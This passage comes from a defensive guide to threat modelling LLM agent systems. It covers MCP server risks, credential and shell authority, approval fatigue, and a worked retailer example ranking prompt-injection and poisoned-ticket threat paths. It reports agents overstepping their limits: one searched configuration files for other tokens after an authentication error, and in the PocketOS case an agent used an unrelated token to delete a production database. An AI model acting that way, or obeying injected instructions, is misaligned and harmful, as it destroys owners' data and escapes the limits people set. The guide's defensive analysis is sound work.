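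They address this with software that records where each file came from. A new file inherits the history of everything the agent used to make it, even if the agent copied nothing sensitive. In tests, the software detected 107 of 120 violations. When it also blocked actions, the share of unsafe actions that one agent completed fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. Most teams won't have such software for a first analysis, but they can apply the same rule by hand when they label files in the diagram.

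If an agent can call another agent, its effective authority includes whatever the other agent will do for it. The shop's order agent has no refund tool, but it can request a refund from the refund agent, so the refund row belongs in the order agent's table too, unless the refund agent independently checks what the customer may do. The team follows these calls until they add no new authority.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains why an agent often fails to object to a task that another agent gives it. The instruction arrives where a user's request would normally be, so the task looks fully authorised. Anthropic's software therefore checks the task when one agent hands it over, and again when the result comes back, because the second agent may have read an injected instruction in the meantime.

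### What MCP servers add

An MCP server adds text to the prompt before the agent uses any of its tools, because the application passes each tool's description to the model. The server's owner should therefore be counted among the people who can write to the prompt. The owner of a currency converter could use its description to instruct the model to include the full order record in every email, and the model might comply even if the agent never converts any currency.

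The owner can also change a description after the customer has approved it. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to MCP systems, calls this a "rug pull" and warned in March that clients did not alert users to such changes. The daily comparison of tool lists that the team set up for its suppliers will detect the change. Blocking the tool until someone approves the new text is safer than sending an alert.

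What a server can do also depends on where it runs. A local server is a program on the user's own computer and normally has that user's rights. Even if it offers only a calculator, it may be able to read every file the user can read, and the table should list that access. A remote server is a network service, so the team has to find out who can connect to it. Either kind may store keys for other services, and each key gets its own row listing everything it gives access to.

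Measurements from 2026 show that unannounced changes are common. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 40.6%, at least one change left every identifier the same. Many of these changes only updated the description, but 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan believes most of these moves were routine, but a customer's software cannot distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

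The registry doesn't record individual tools, so that study couldn't measure changes to them. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared successive versions of servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. Version numbers don't reliably signal changes in a tool's behaviour. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same calls to tools on 16 servers for up to 77 days, and seven tools gave different results although no server's version number had changed. At least one of these tools reports current conditions, so a different result doesn't always mean the tool works differently.

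Openly malicious descriptions seem to be rare. Kraishan searched the source code of 14,353 servers for hidden instructions in tool descriptions and found none, though the search would have missed disguised ones.

Weak access control is much more common. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used search engines for internet-connected systems to find 7,973 live servers, and confirmed each by opening an MCP connection. Of these, 40.55% required no authentication, 29% used a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records. The researchers could test 119 of the OAuth servers from start to finish, and every one had at least one flaw, but servers that can be tested this way may not be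 typical.

In July, Padilla confirmed 640 production servers on the internet and tested 414 of them (*Exposed by Design*, 2026). Of those tested, 91.8% did not use OAuth, though some may use fixed keys and so not be open to everyone. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70%. Padilla also counted 687 tools that could run shell commands without access controls, and found that 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared within three days.

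Neither scan covers servers on private networks, so a team can't use these percentages to estimate the risk from its own servers. They are still a good reason to try connecting to each server without a password or key. If a server returns a list of tools, it has a security problem.

### Shells, browsers and code execution

A shell, which runs typed commands, may appear in the tool list as a single function called "run command". It can do whatever the environment it runs in permits, so no list of functions can describe its authority. The same is true of a tool that executes code. A browser can act on every website where the user is already signed in.

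To map such a tool, someone signs in to the agent's machine with the agent's account and records:

- the files it can read or change, including the agent's own settings;
- the keys, tokens and passwords in those files and in the environment variables;
- the network addresses it can reach;
- the websites where its browser is signed in.

Credentials matter even if no tool uses them, because an agent may search for them. Anthropic recorded an incident in which an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. The agent's settings matter because changing them can give it more authority. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform that lets coding agents edit files in the user's project freely but, partly for this reason, always asks before they write anywhere else in the home directory.

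Blocking individual commands is a weak limit on what an agent can do. If a rule forbids the delete command, the agent can write a Python program that deletes the same file. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what agents may do, raises the question of what "deny" means when an agent can find another way. Rules that allow commands have the same weakness. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of the active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover Python or a similar language, which in practice permits almost anything.

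Restricting the environment works better. The agent can run on a disposable machine that contains only the project's files, has no stored credentials and can reach only a short list of addresses. This also shortens the table. The disadvantage is that somebody has to change the environment whenever the agent needs something new.

### The PocketOS case

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which PocketOS uses for testing. It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

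The agent found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete data. With one request, the agent deleted the production data and the backups in the same volume. The deletion took nine seconds, and no attacker was involved. The latest usable backup was three months old.

Crane wrote that every Railway token has full rights. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed and that this one had access to the whole account, but he concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. He also says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway has since recovered the database. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the recovery. Both companies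 had reputations to protect, but they agree on the token, the single request and the lack of any confirmation step.

An authority table for the token could have looked very different depending on how PocketOS filled it in:

| Field | Based on the token's purpose | Based on a check of the token |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Add and remove web domains | Any operation, including deleting a volume |
| Resource | Web domains | Everything in the account, including production |
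| Identity | A token for domain work | An account-wide token in a file the agent can read |
| Limits on parameters | Domain names | None |
| Reversible? | Yes | Not through this route, and the backups are in the same volume |
| Approval by a person? | The agent's instructions restrict destructive commands | None that Railway enforces |

The identity entry would have shown that the agent could use the token, and the resource and reversibility entries would have shown how much could be lost. Any of these entries could have led PocketOS to remove the token from the machine, replace it with one that had narrower permissions or keep a backup elsewhere.

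The row would exist only if somebody had searched the agent's machine for credentials, because a list of the agent's tools would have shown only "shell". Crane didn't know what the token could do, and the right questions look more obvious after the incident than they were before it. A team can test a token safely by trying to list projects that the token shouldn't give access to.

When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it listed the rules it had broken. The agent wrote this explanation afterwards, so it's weak evidence of what caused the deletion, but the case does show that written instructions did not prevent it. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (1 May 2026) announced that customers can now reverse a deletion made through the API within 48 hours, as they already could on the website.

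### How far to rely on human approval

A "yes" in the approval column indicates a safeguard only if the person would refuse a bad request. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. Its test with paid testers provides better evidence. They refused about 17% of planted commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have taken less care because the code wasn't theirs.

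Approval requests often give people too little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in real products show one line with the raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the request did not make the effect clear. For example, a person who approves "python3 setup.py" approves whatever that script contains.

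Better information helps. In their experiment, Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe:

| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original rules and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
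| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The benefit of stating the combined effect is uncertain, because the difference between the last two rows could be chance. Even with the best version, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. A company would probably get worse results in practice, since the volunteers judged only 12 requests, half of them unsafe, and an employee who sees one bad request in a thousand will be less alert.

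Attention may also fade over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people of code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code as they gained experience. The researchers suspect habit, but they did not measure code quality directly, so the agents may have improved.

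There is some evidence that people take larger decisions more seriously. Anthropic says users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests to take individual actions. Users may reject many plans because they want a different design, not because they notice a danger. Still, asking for approval rarely and for whole outcomes seems more promising than asking at every step. The agent can read files and take other easily reversible actions without approval if it stays inside a restricted environment.

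Automatic approval can also fail. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, Anthropic's software let 17% through. The company still recommends careful human review for important infrastructure.

The team should replace "yes" in the approval column with the approver's name, the number of requests they get each day and exactly what they see. If one employee had to approve 200 refunds in a seven-hour day, they would have about two minutes for each, even with no other work. The team can also occasionally send a harmless but obviously wrong request to check whether the approver refuses it.

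Approval works best alongside a fixed limit. Suppose an injected instruction makes the support agent request ten refunds of £100 each. If the employee approves 55% of them, as the volunteers did with a short description, the shop loses about £550. If the payment code also caps the agent's payouts at £200 a day, the shop can't lose more than £200 that day, even if the employee approves all ten.

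## Ranking the first threats, with a worked example

Once the map of a system is complete, the team writes down its first threats as paths, each leading from an action a person or supplier can take to the loss that could result. It then ranks the paths and gives each one an owner. The example below follows the whole procedure. The retailer, its staff and all the figures are invented. The retailer is larger than the shop in earlier sections and trades in dollars.

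The retailer's support agent reads web chat and email. It uses a hosted model and retrieves help articles and past support tickets. It can look up orders, change delivery addresses, send email and refund up to $200. It handles 4,000 conversations a day, and its service account can read 1.2 million customer records.

### The completed map

| Scope field | Entry |
|---|---|
| User task | A customer writes about an order, and the agent answers, changes the address or pays a refund. These jobs share one prompt and one set of tools, so they count as one task. |
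| Components in | Chat page, mail intake, prompt assembly, search index, tool runner, four tools, conversation logs |
| Components out | The inside of the model, which the retailer can't inspect (the procurement lead sends written questions); the stock system, which the agent can't reach (operations manager) |
| Life-cycle stages | Operation, and any change to the model, prompt or tools |
| Adversaries | Anyone who can send an email or open a chat, including real customers; anyone who steals the service account's key. Internal audit covers dishonest employees. |
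| Kinds of harm | Attacks, and accidents that move money or expose personal data |
| Assumptions | Prompt injection can succeed. The supplier may change the model without notice. |
| Never do | Show an order to anyone except the customer who placed it; refund more than an order cost; email any address except the one on the customer's account |
| People needed | Application developer (12 hours), facilitator (10), head of support (6), payments engineer (6), search engineer (6) |
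| Time limit | 40 hours within two weeks |
| Finishing condition | The team has examined every flow across a trust boundary; every "never do" entry has a tested control or appears among the threats; every high-ranking threat has an owner, a response and a date |

The short asset list has five entries:

| Asset | Where it lives | Who can change it | Property | What follows if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
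| Customer records | Customer database | Order service, support staff | Confidentiality | Names, addresses and purchases leak |
| Refund function | Payments service | Payments engineers | Integrity | The retailer pays false refunds |
| Past tickets | Search index | Anyone who writes to support | Integrity | A stranger's text enters other people's conversations |
| Service account key | Secrets store | Platform team | Confidentiality | A thief reads every record without using the agent |
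| Hosted model | Supplier's servers | The supplier | Integrity | Decisions change although the retailer has altered nothing |

In words, the data flows are:

1. A customer signs in and types into the chat page, so the application knows who they are.
2. Anyone can email the support address. The application identifies the customer by the sender's address, which is easy to forge.
3. Prompt assembly joins the system prompt, the message, related help articles and past tickets on a similar topic.
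4. The hosted model returns a reply or a tool request.
5. The tool runner carries out the request, and the result goes back to prompt assembly.
6. The reply goes to the customer's browser or to the address that sent the email.
7. Every night, a scheduled job adds the day's closed tickets to the search index without anyone reading them.

Chat messages, emails and past tickets all contain text from outsiders, so everything the model produces gets a red mark. The authority table shows what that output can do:

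| Tool | Resource | Identity it runs under | Limits on parameters | Reversible? | Approval by a person? | Where the result goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up orders | All 1.2 million records | Service account | None | A leak is permanent | No | Prompt, logs |
| Change an address | Orders awaiting dispatch | Service account | Must be a real address | Until dispatch | No | Order database, courier |
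| Send an email | Mail service | Support mailbox | None | No | No | Any address |
| Pay a refund | Payments service | Service account | $200 or the order's price, whichever is lower; one per conversation | Rarely | No | The card that paid, prompt, logs |

Two of the three "never do" entries have no control enforcing them, because the lookup tool can open any order and the email tool can send to any address. Both entries therefore belong among the threats.

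### Four threat paths

A one-line threat such as "an attacker injects a prompt through the knowledge base" is too vague for anyone to know what to fix. In their healthcare study, Nagaraja and Bahsi divide each attack into its preconditions, execution and final impact. The preconditions are usually the most useful to defenders, because removing one stops the attack before it begins.

| Path | Preconditions | Execution | Final impact |
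|---|---|---|---|
| Email refunds | Anyone can email the agent, and nothing limits the day's total refunds | An attacker sends many emails that claim lost parcels or contain instructions to the model | Refunds for goods that arrived |
| Record disclosure | The lookup tool opens any order, and the email tool writes to any address | An attacker gets the agent to look up other people's orders and send them out | Names, addresses and purchases leak |
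| Poisoned ticket | Closed tickets enter the index unread | An attacker writes a ticket about late parcels that contains instructions. The agent later retrieves it when other customers ask about late parcels | The agent leaks orders or gives customers a false telephone number |
| Model change | The application asks for a model name that always points to the newest version | The supplier updates the model, and the new version reads the refund policy more generously | Wrong refunds until somebody notices |

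After planting the poisoned ticket, the attacker has to wait but needs no further access. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* notes that an injection in a document store persists after the session ends and can affect every later conversation that reads from the store.

The model change has no attacker, so a team that asks only "who would attack us?" will miss it. Nagaraja and Bahsi list model replacement as a threat in which an attacker swaps in a malicious version. The retailer also needs to consider a supplier's routine update.

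### How large the losses could be

If every conversation in a typical day led to a $200 refund, the retailer would lose 4,000 × $200 = $800,000. That is an extreme case, because it would need 4,000 orders that each cost at least $200. But the loss could be even larger, since nothing stops an attacker from starting more than the usual 4,000 conversations. With 10,000 extra emails, it could reach $2.8 million.

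A daily refund cap of $5,000 in the payments service allows only 25 full refunds a day, however many emails arrive, and cuts the $800,000 daily loss by a factor of 160. If nobody noticed the attack for a week, the retailer would lose at most $35,000, compared with $5.6 million at normal traffic without the cap.

The right cap depends on how much the agent refunds to honest customers. Suppose it normally pays 80 refunds a day averaging $40, or $3,200 in total. A $5,000 cap leaves $1,800 to spare, though refunds may exceed it after a holiday. Requests above the cap should wait for an employee. An attacker could deliberately use up the cap with only 25 emails, and honest customers would then have to wait too. Separate caps of $1,000 for email and $4,000 for chat would stop an email attack from blocking chat refunds.

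The cap also has to work when requests arrive together. If the payments service checks the day's total before recording other refunds in progress, many requests can pass at once. A tester can check for this by sending 50 simultaneous requests for $200 in a test environment, where exactly 25 should succeed.

A refund cap does not protect customer records. If each conversation exposed one record, copying all 1.2 million would take 300 days at normal traffic. But the lookup tool does not enforce that rate. Someone who stole the service account's key and made ten lookups a second would finish in about 33 hours. An attacker using the chat would be slower because the model has to run between lookups, but the retailer has not measured how much slower.

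The harm from a poisoned ticket depends on how often the agent retrieves it. If 1% of conversations concern late parcels and the agent retrieves the ticket in all of them, the ticket reaches 40 conversations a day and 1,200 a month.

For the model change, suppose the new version pays refunds in 4% of conversations instead of 2%. The agent would pay 160 refunds a day, and the extra 80 would cost $3,200 a day, or $22,400 a week. The cap reduces the extra cost to $1,800 a day. It also makes the problem visible, because the agent would reach the cap every day.

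### The ranking

The team ranks the paths by worst credible harm and uses likelihood to choose the response.

| Rank | Path | Worst credible harm | Owner | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record disclosure | Permanent exposure of up to 1.2 million people | Lead engineer for orders | Make the order service return only the identified customer's orders |
| 2 | Email refunds | $800,000 a day at normal traffic | Payments engineer | Set the daily cap in the payments service |
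| 3 | Poisoned ticket | Leaked orders, or false information in about 1,200 conversations a month | Search engineer | Stop the nightly job and take customers' text out of the index |
| 4 | Model change | About $22,400 a week in wrong refunds | Application developer | Ask for a dated version and test each new one before switching |

The poisoned ticket's rank is debatable. Its planted instructions can currently trigger the same lookup and email tools as any other injection, so the worst harm is the same as for record disclosure. The team ranks it third because restricting the lookup tool would remove most of that harm from both paths. If the restriction is delayed, the poisoned ticket moves up to second.

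The fixes also go live in a different order from the ranking. The payments engineer can add the cap in a day, and it shouldn't wait for the order service's identity check, which may take two weeks. In the meantime, the retailer can reduce the risk of disclosure by limiting the email tool and all replies to the address on the customer's account, so that someone who forges that address wouldn't receive the answer. The retailer can also pause order lookups for email until the check is ready.

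Nagaraja and Bahsi rank by multiplication. They score impact from 1 to 5, and base likelihood on how much technical skill and knowledge of the business the attack requires. For an attacker who wants to interfere with medical procedures, the results are:

| Risk in the healthcare assistant | Likelihood | Impact | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
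| Unauthorised procedure | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's details mixed into another's session | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Sorting by impact alone would give the same order, except that medication advice and unauthorised procedures would tie, so likelihood adds little to the ranking here. Nagaraja and Bahsi have not yet checked their scores with doctors and security practitioners.

How they handle alternative routes is more useful for the retailer. They score each risk by the easiest route to it, and note that the score has to change if a defence closes that route. After the order service restricts lookups, the easiest way to read everyone's records may be to steal the service account's key. The team should then keep record disclosure on the list and rescore it based on the theft of the key.

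### What the team still does not know

The team records its open questions beside the ranking, with the person who will answer each one and what the answer could change:

- **Does anything else use the service account?** If so, restricting the agent alone leaves other programs able to read every record. The platform team can check the logs.
- **Can an outsider guess order numbers?** If they run in sequence, both disclosure and false refunds become easier. The lead engineer for orders can find out in minutes.
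- **Does the index already contain planted instructions?** The search engineer can look for obvious ones, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the index is clean.
- **How much notice does the supplier give before it changes or withdraws a model?** The procurement lead has asked and may wait weeks for an answer.
- **How much does the agent refund on the busiest day of the year?** The head of support needs this figure before the holidays to set the cap.

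The first actions make sense whatever the answers to these questions are, so the team doesn't need to delay them. The team also doesn't know how often people will attempt these attacks. This matters more for staffing than for the cap, because someone has to handle the refunds that the cap holds back.

### Checking for missed threats

Only now does the team open the catalogues. The four below are enough for a first analysis.

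| Catalogue | What it contains | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Ten kinds of risk in software built on a language model, with attack scenarios and mitigations | Every language model system, as a quick check |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Ten risks of systems that plan and act, such as tool misuse | The system has tools, memory or several agents |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' aims and techniques against AI systems, with case studies | The team has a path and wants to know how attackers might carry out one step |
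| MAESTRO | Seven layers of an agent system, with typical threats for each | The team suspects it has forgotten a whole part of the system |

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, revised its language model list in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the new order:

1. prompt injection
2. sensitive information disclosure
3. excessive agency, meaning too many tools, permissions or freedoms
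4. supply chain risks
5. data and model poisoning
6. unbounded consumption, meaning uncontrolled use of the model that runs up costs or overloads the service
7. misinformation
8. hidden context exposure, which includes leaks of the system prompt
9. vector and embedding weaknesses, which concern the stores behind retrieval
10. improper output handling, meaning that other software uses the model's output without checking it

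OWASP (2026) says it drew on thousands of real incidents, but incident data counts for only 25% of the ranking and practitioners' views for 75%, according to Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. The two can produce very different rankings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not make the list on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because teams defend against it heavily, so few successful attacks reach public databases. That may be true, but the counts would also be low if attackers rarely tried it. Either way, the list's order describes the industry in general and shouldn't decide how the retailer ranks its own threats.

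The agentic list dates from December 2025. OWASP (2025) says the entries respond to real incidents, such as hidden prompts that made assistants leak data. The ten risks are goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents.

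*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) introduced MAESTRO. Its layers are the model, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. Huang lists about 50 threats across these layers and a few more that spread from one layer to another. He reports no test of the method. Many of the threats, such as manipulation of agent marketplaces, won't apply to a single support agent.

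Once the team has finished the map, it can go through the catalogues and ask where on the map each threat could occur. If a threat couldn't occur anywhere, the team writes down why and moves on. For example, it can quickly dismiss "Unexpected code execution" because the retailer's agent has no tool that runs code. If the team started with the catalogues instead, it would have more than 70 headings before it knew which ones applied, and would probably copy them straight into the threat list.

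The check takes the retailer's team under an hour and adds four threats:

- **Improper output handling.** Nobody has tested whether the chat page loads images from addresses in the model's reply. If it does, the reply can leak data even after the team restricts the email tool.
- **Unbounded consumption.** A script could open thousands of chats and run up the model supplier's bill, because only refunds have a limit.
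- **Exploitation of people's trust.** The new cap sends some refunds to employees, who see the agent's summary of each request. An attacker who can influence the agent can also influence the summary, so employees should see the order record and the original message.
- **Leaks through monitoring.** MAESTRO lists these under evaluation and monitoring. The logs were in the scope statement but missing from the asset list, although they contain every order the agent looks up.

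The team's own fix created the trust threat, so it is worth briefly checking the catalogues again after the team has chosen its first actions.

### Starting from scenarios

The team found the four paths through scenario-based analysis, which means imagining a particular attack and following it through the system. In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Christian Schneider (2026) argues for starting this way, based on his reviews of agent systems. He traces each scenario through five zones: inputs, planning, tools, memory and communication between agents. He then turns the most serious scenarios into attack trees and labels the steps with entries from OWASP's agentic list. Finally, he goes through MAESTRO's layers to look for gaps.

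Schneider supports this order with the example of an email assistant like the one in the EchoLeak attack. A reviewer who applies STRIDE to each component might find that the mailbox has access controls, the retrieval code filters its input, only authorised staff can change the prompt, and the tools are on an approved list. Every component passes, but the attack still works because it uses each one as designed. He accepts that STRIDE can reveal the problem if the reviewer applies it to the whole path.

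The retailer's refund tool fails in the same way. It checks the order's price, pays only the original card and keeps each refund below $200, so a review of that component alone would find little wrong. The team sees the danger when it traces how a stranger's email reaches the tool and asks how many refunds such emails could trigger in a day.

Scenarios depend on what the participants can imagine. The retailer's team didn't think of images in the chat window until it opened the catalogues, but it found the missing daily limit only by following a path through its own system. This is a good reason to use both scenarios and catalogues, starting with scenarios, although neither Schneider nor Huang has compared the two orders in a trial.

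Labels from a catalogue can also give false comfort. In May 2026, OWASP published a table linking its agentic risks to the requirements of AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents. Schneider highlights its warning that the table "identifies relevance, not sufficiency". Likewise, a threat list with a tick beside every OWASP heading may still be insufficient.

### Three methods tried on one system

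The study of a company's email-to-report system by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also shows, category by category, what AI-specific methods find. The researchers searched the literature in June 2025, found 337 papers and kept eight that described suitable methods. They wanted methods that were designed for generative AI and had already been through a case study. Only two met both conditions, so they relaxed the second to add another:

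- **The AI-as-a-Service framework** groups assets into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats for each group.
- **ADMIn** starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- **ThreatFinderAI** is a software tool. It adds AI assets, such as prompts, to the data flow diagram and takes threats from MITRE ATLAS and another OWASP catalogue, the AI Exchange.

The company's diagram has ten processes, 27 data flows, seven data stores and two external entities. The researchers took the threats that each method found in the four AI processes and their adjacent data flows, and matched them to the categories in OWASP's 2025 list. Each cell shows how many parts of the system a method linked to a category.

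| OWASP category (2025) | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | None | 4 processes | 4 processes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4 processes | 3 flows | 4 processes, 3 flows |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | None | None | None |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 processes, 5 flows | 4 processes, 5 flows | 8 flows |
| Improper output handling | None | None | None |
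| Excessive agency | None | None | None |
| System prompt leakage | None | None | None |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | None | None | None |
| Unbounded consumption | 2 processes | 2 processes | 2 processes |

The AI-as-a-Service framework covered three of the nine applicable categories, and the other two methods covered four each. All three missed the same five, including excessive agency and supply chain, which are third and fourth on OWASP's 2026 list.

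Some of the gaps probably come from the methods. The researchers say that none of the three methods offered a way to draw supply chain parts, such as outside libraries, or a list of threats to them. A wider diagram wouldn't have fixed that. System prompt leakage and misinformation can arise inside the four processes the researchers examined, so the narrow scope doesn't easily explain those gaps either.

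Scope could matter more for improper output handling and excessive agency. The analysis stopped at the flow leaving each AI process, so it couldn't show how a bad output would affect the other six processes, which include customer registration and the dashboards. Excessive agency also depends on what a system can do, and the published description mentions no tools for paying or deleting anything, so there may have been little to find.

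The researchers had no independent list of the system's real threats, so a "none" in the table could mean that a method missed a danger or the danger was small. They also left a category blank when the match was unclear, which may have hidden partial coverage. Repeating the analysis on all 27 flows would show how much the scope affected the results. An agent with powerful tools would be a better test of excessive agency.

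The seven employees surveyed, who had only read a report on the methods, rated ThreatFinderAI highest on every question. They considered prompt injection, data poisoning and leaks the most valuable findings. One wrote about leaks through cloud services, "we wouldn't have caught that on our own". To use such a method regularly, they wanted templates, short training and a connection to their existing work-tracking system.

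The gaps in the table are a reason for the retailer not to rely on an AI-specific method alone. Using a method with these gaps, the retailer might find that an email can manipulate the model but miss the refund tool's lack of a daily limit and the supplier's model update. The authority table and the list of dependencies cover both.

### Automated threat modelling tools

Some tools are designed to do this work from a diagram. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. The user submits an image of the diagram, three models that can read images each list the threats they identify, and another language model combines the lists into one threat model.

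The researchers trained the image-reading models on about 1,200 software-generated diagrams with the threats already labelled. They claim that ASTRIDE significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification, but they report no accuracy figure and no count of real threats found or missed. They measured loss, which shows how closely a model's output matches the labelled examples. The loss was consistently higher on diagrams outside the training set than on those in it. The researchers acknowledge that this suggests overfitting, meaning that the model had partly memorised its training examples.

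The rest of the evaluation consists of sample outputs. For one sample diagram, a model listed only prompt injection before training, then added context poisoning and unsafe tool invocation afterwards. These categories would fit almost any agent with memory and tools. Nobody compared the results with an expert's analysis of a working system.

Even a much better model could analyse only what the diagram contains. If the retailer's team left out the nightly job that indexes closed tickets, the tool would have no basis for connecting one customer's complaint with another customer's conversation. If the team wrote "refund" on the diagram without the limits, the tool couldn't calculate a loss of $800,000. The team would still have to do most of the work described in earlier sections, and a neat automatic report might make them less likely to notice what was missing.

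TITO reads source code, so it doesn't need the drawing. Leath and Huang (2026) report in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that TITO scanned a sample agent in about three seconds and found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. One threat was an unchecked path from a user's message to a tool that runs shell commands. Leath and Huang helped to build TITO and give no figures for missed threats or false alarms. They also write that every agent with tool access has critical findings, so a critical finding doesn't help much in deciding which agent to fix first.

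Code also omits some of the information a threat model needs. TITO covers only the first three of MAESTRO's layers. The retailer's code might show a call to the order service, but the service account's read access to 1.2 million records is set in the database. The supplier's model updates don't appear in the code either. However, TITO can compare two versions of the code and report only the new threats, so it is more promising for keeping a finished threat model up to date than for producing the first one.

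A team can test a diagram-based tool in an afternoon with a diagram it has already analysed by hand. The retailer's team would submit its own diagram, then count how many of the eight threats it identified by hand the tool also finds, and how many of the tool's additional threats are real. The team would then delete the arrow from the ticket index to prompt assembly and run the tool again. If the report still lists poisoned tickets as a threat, the tool is probably producing a standard list without using the diagram.
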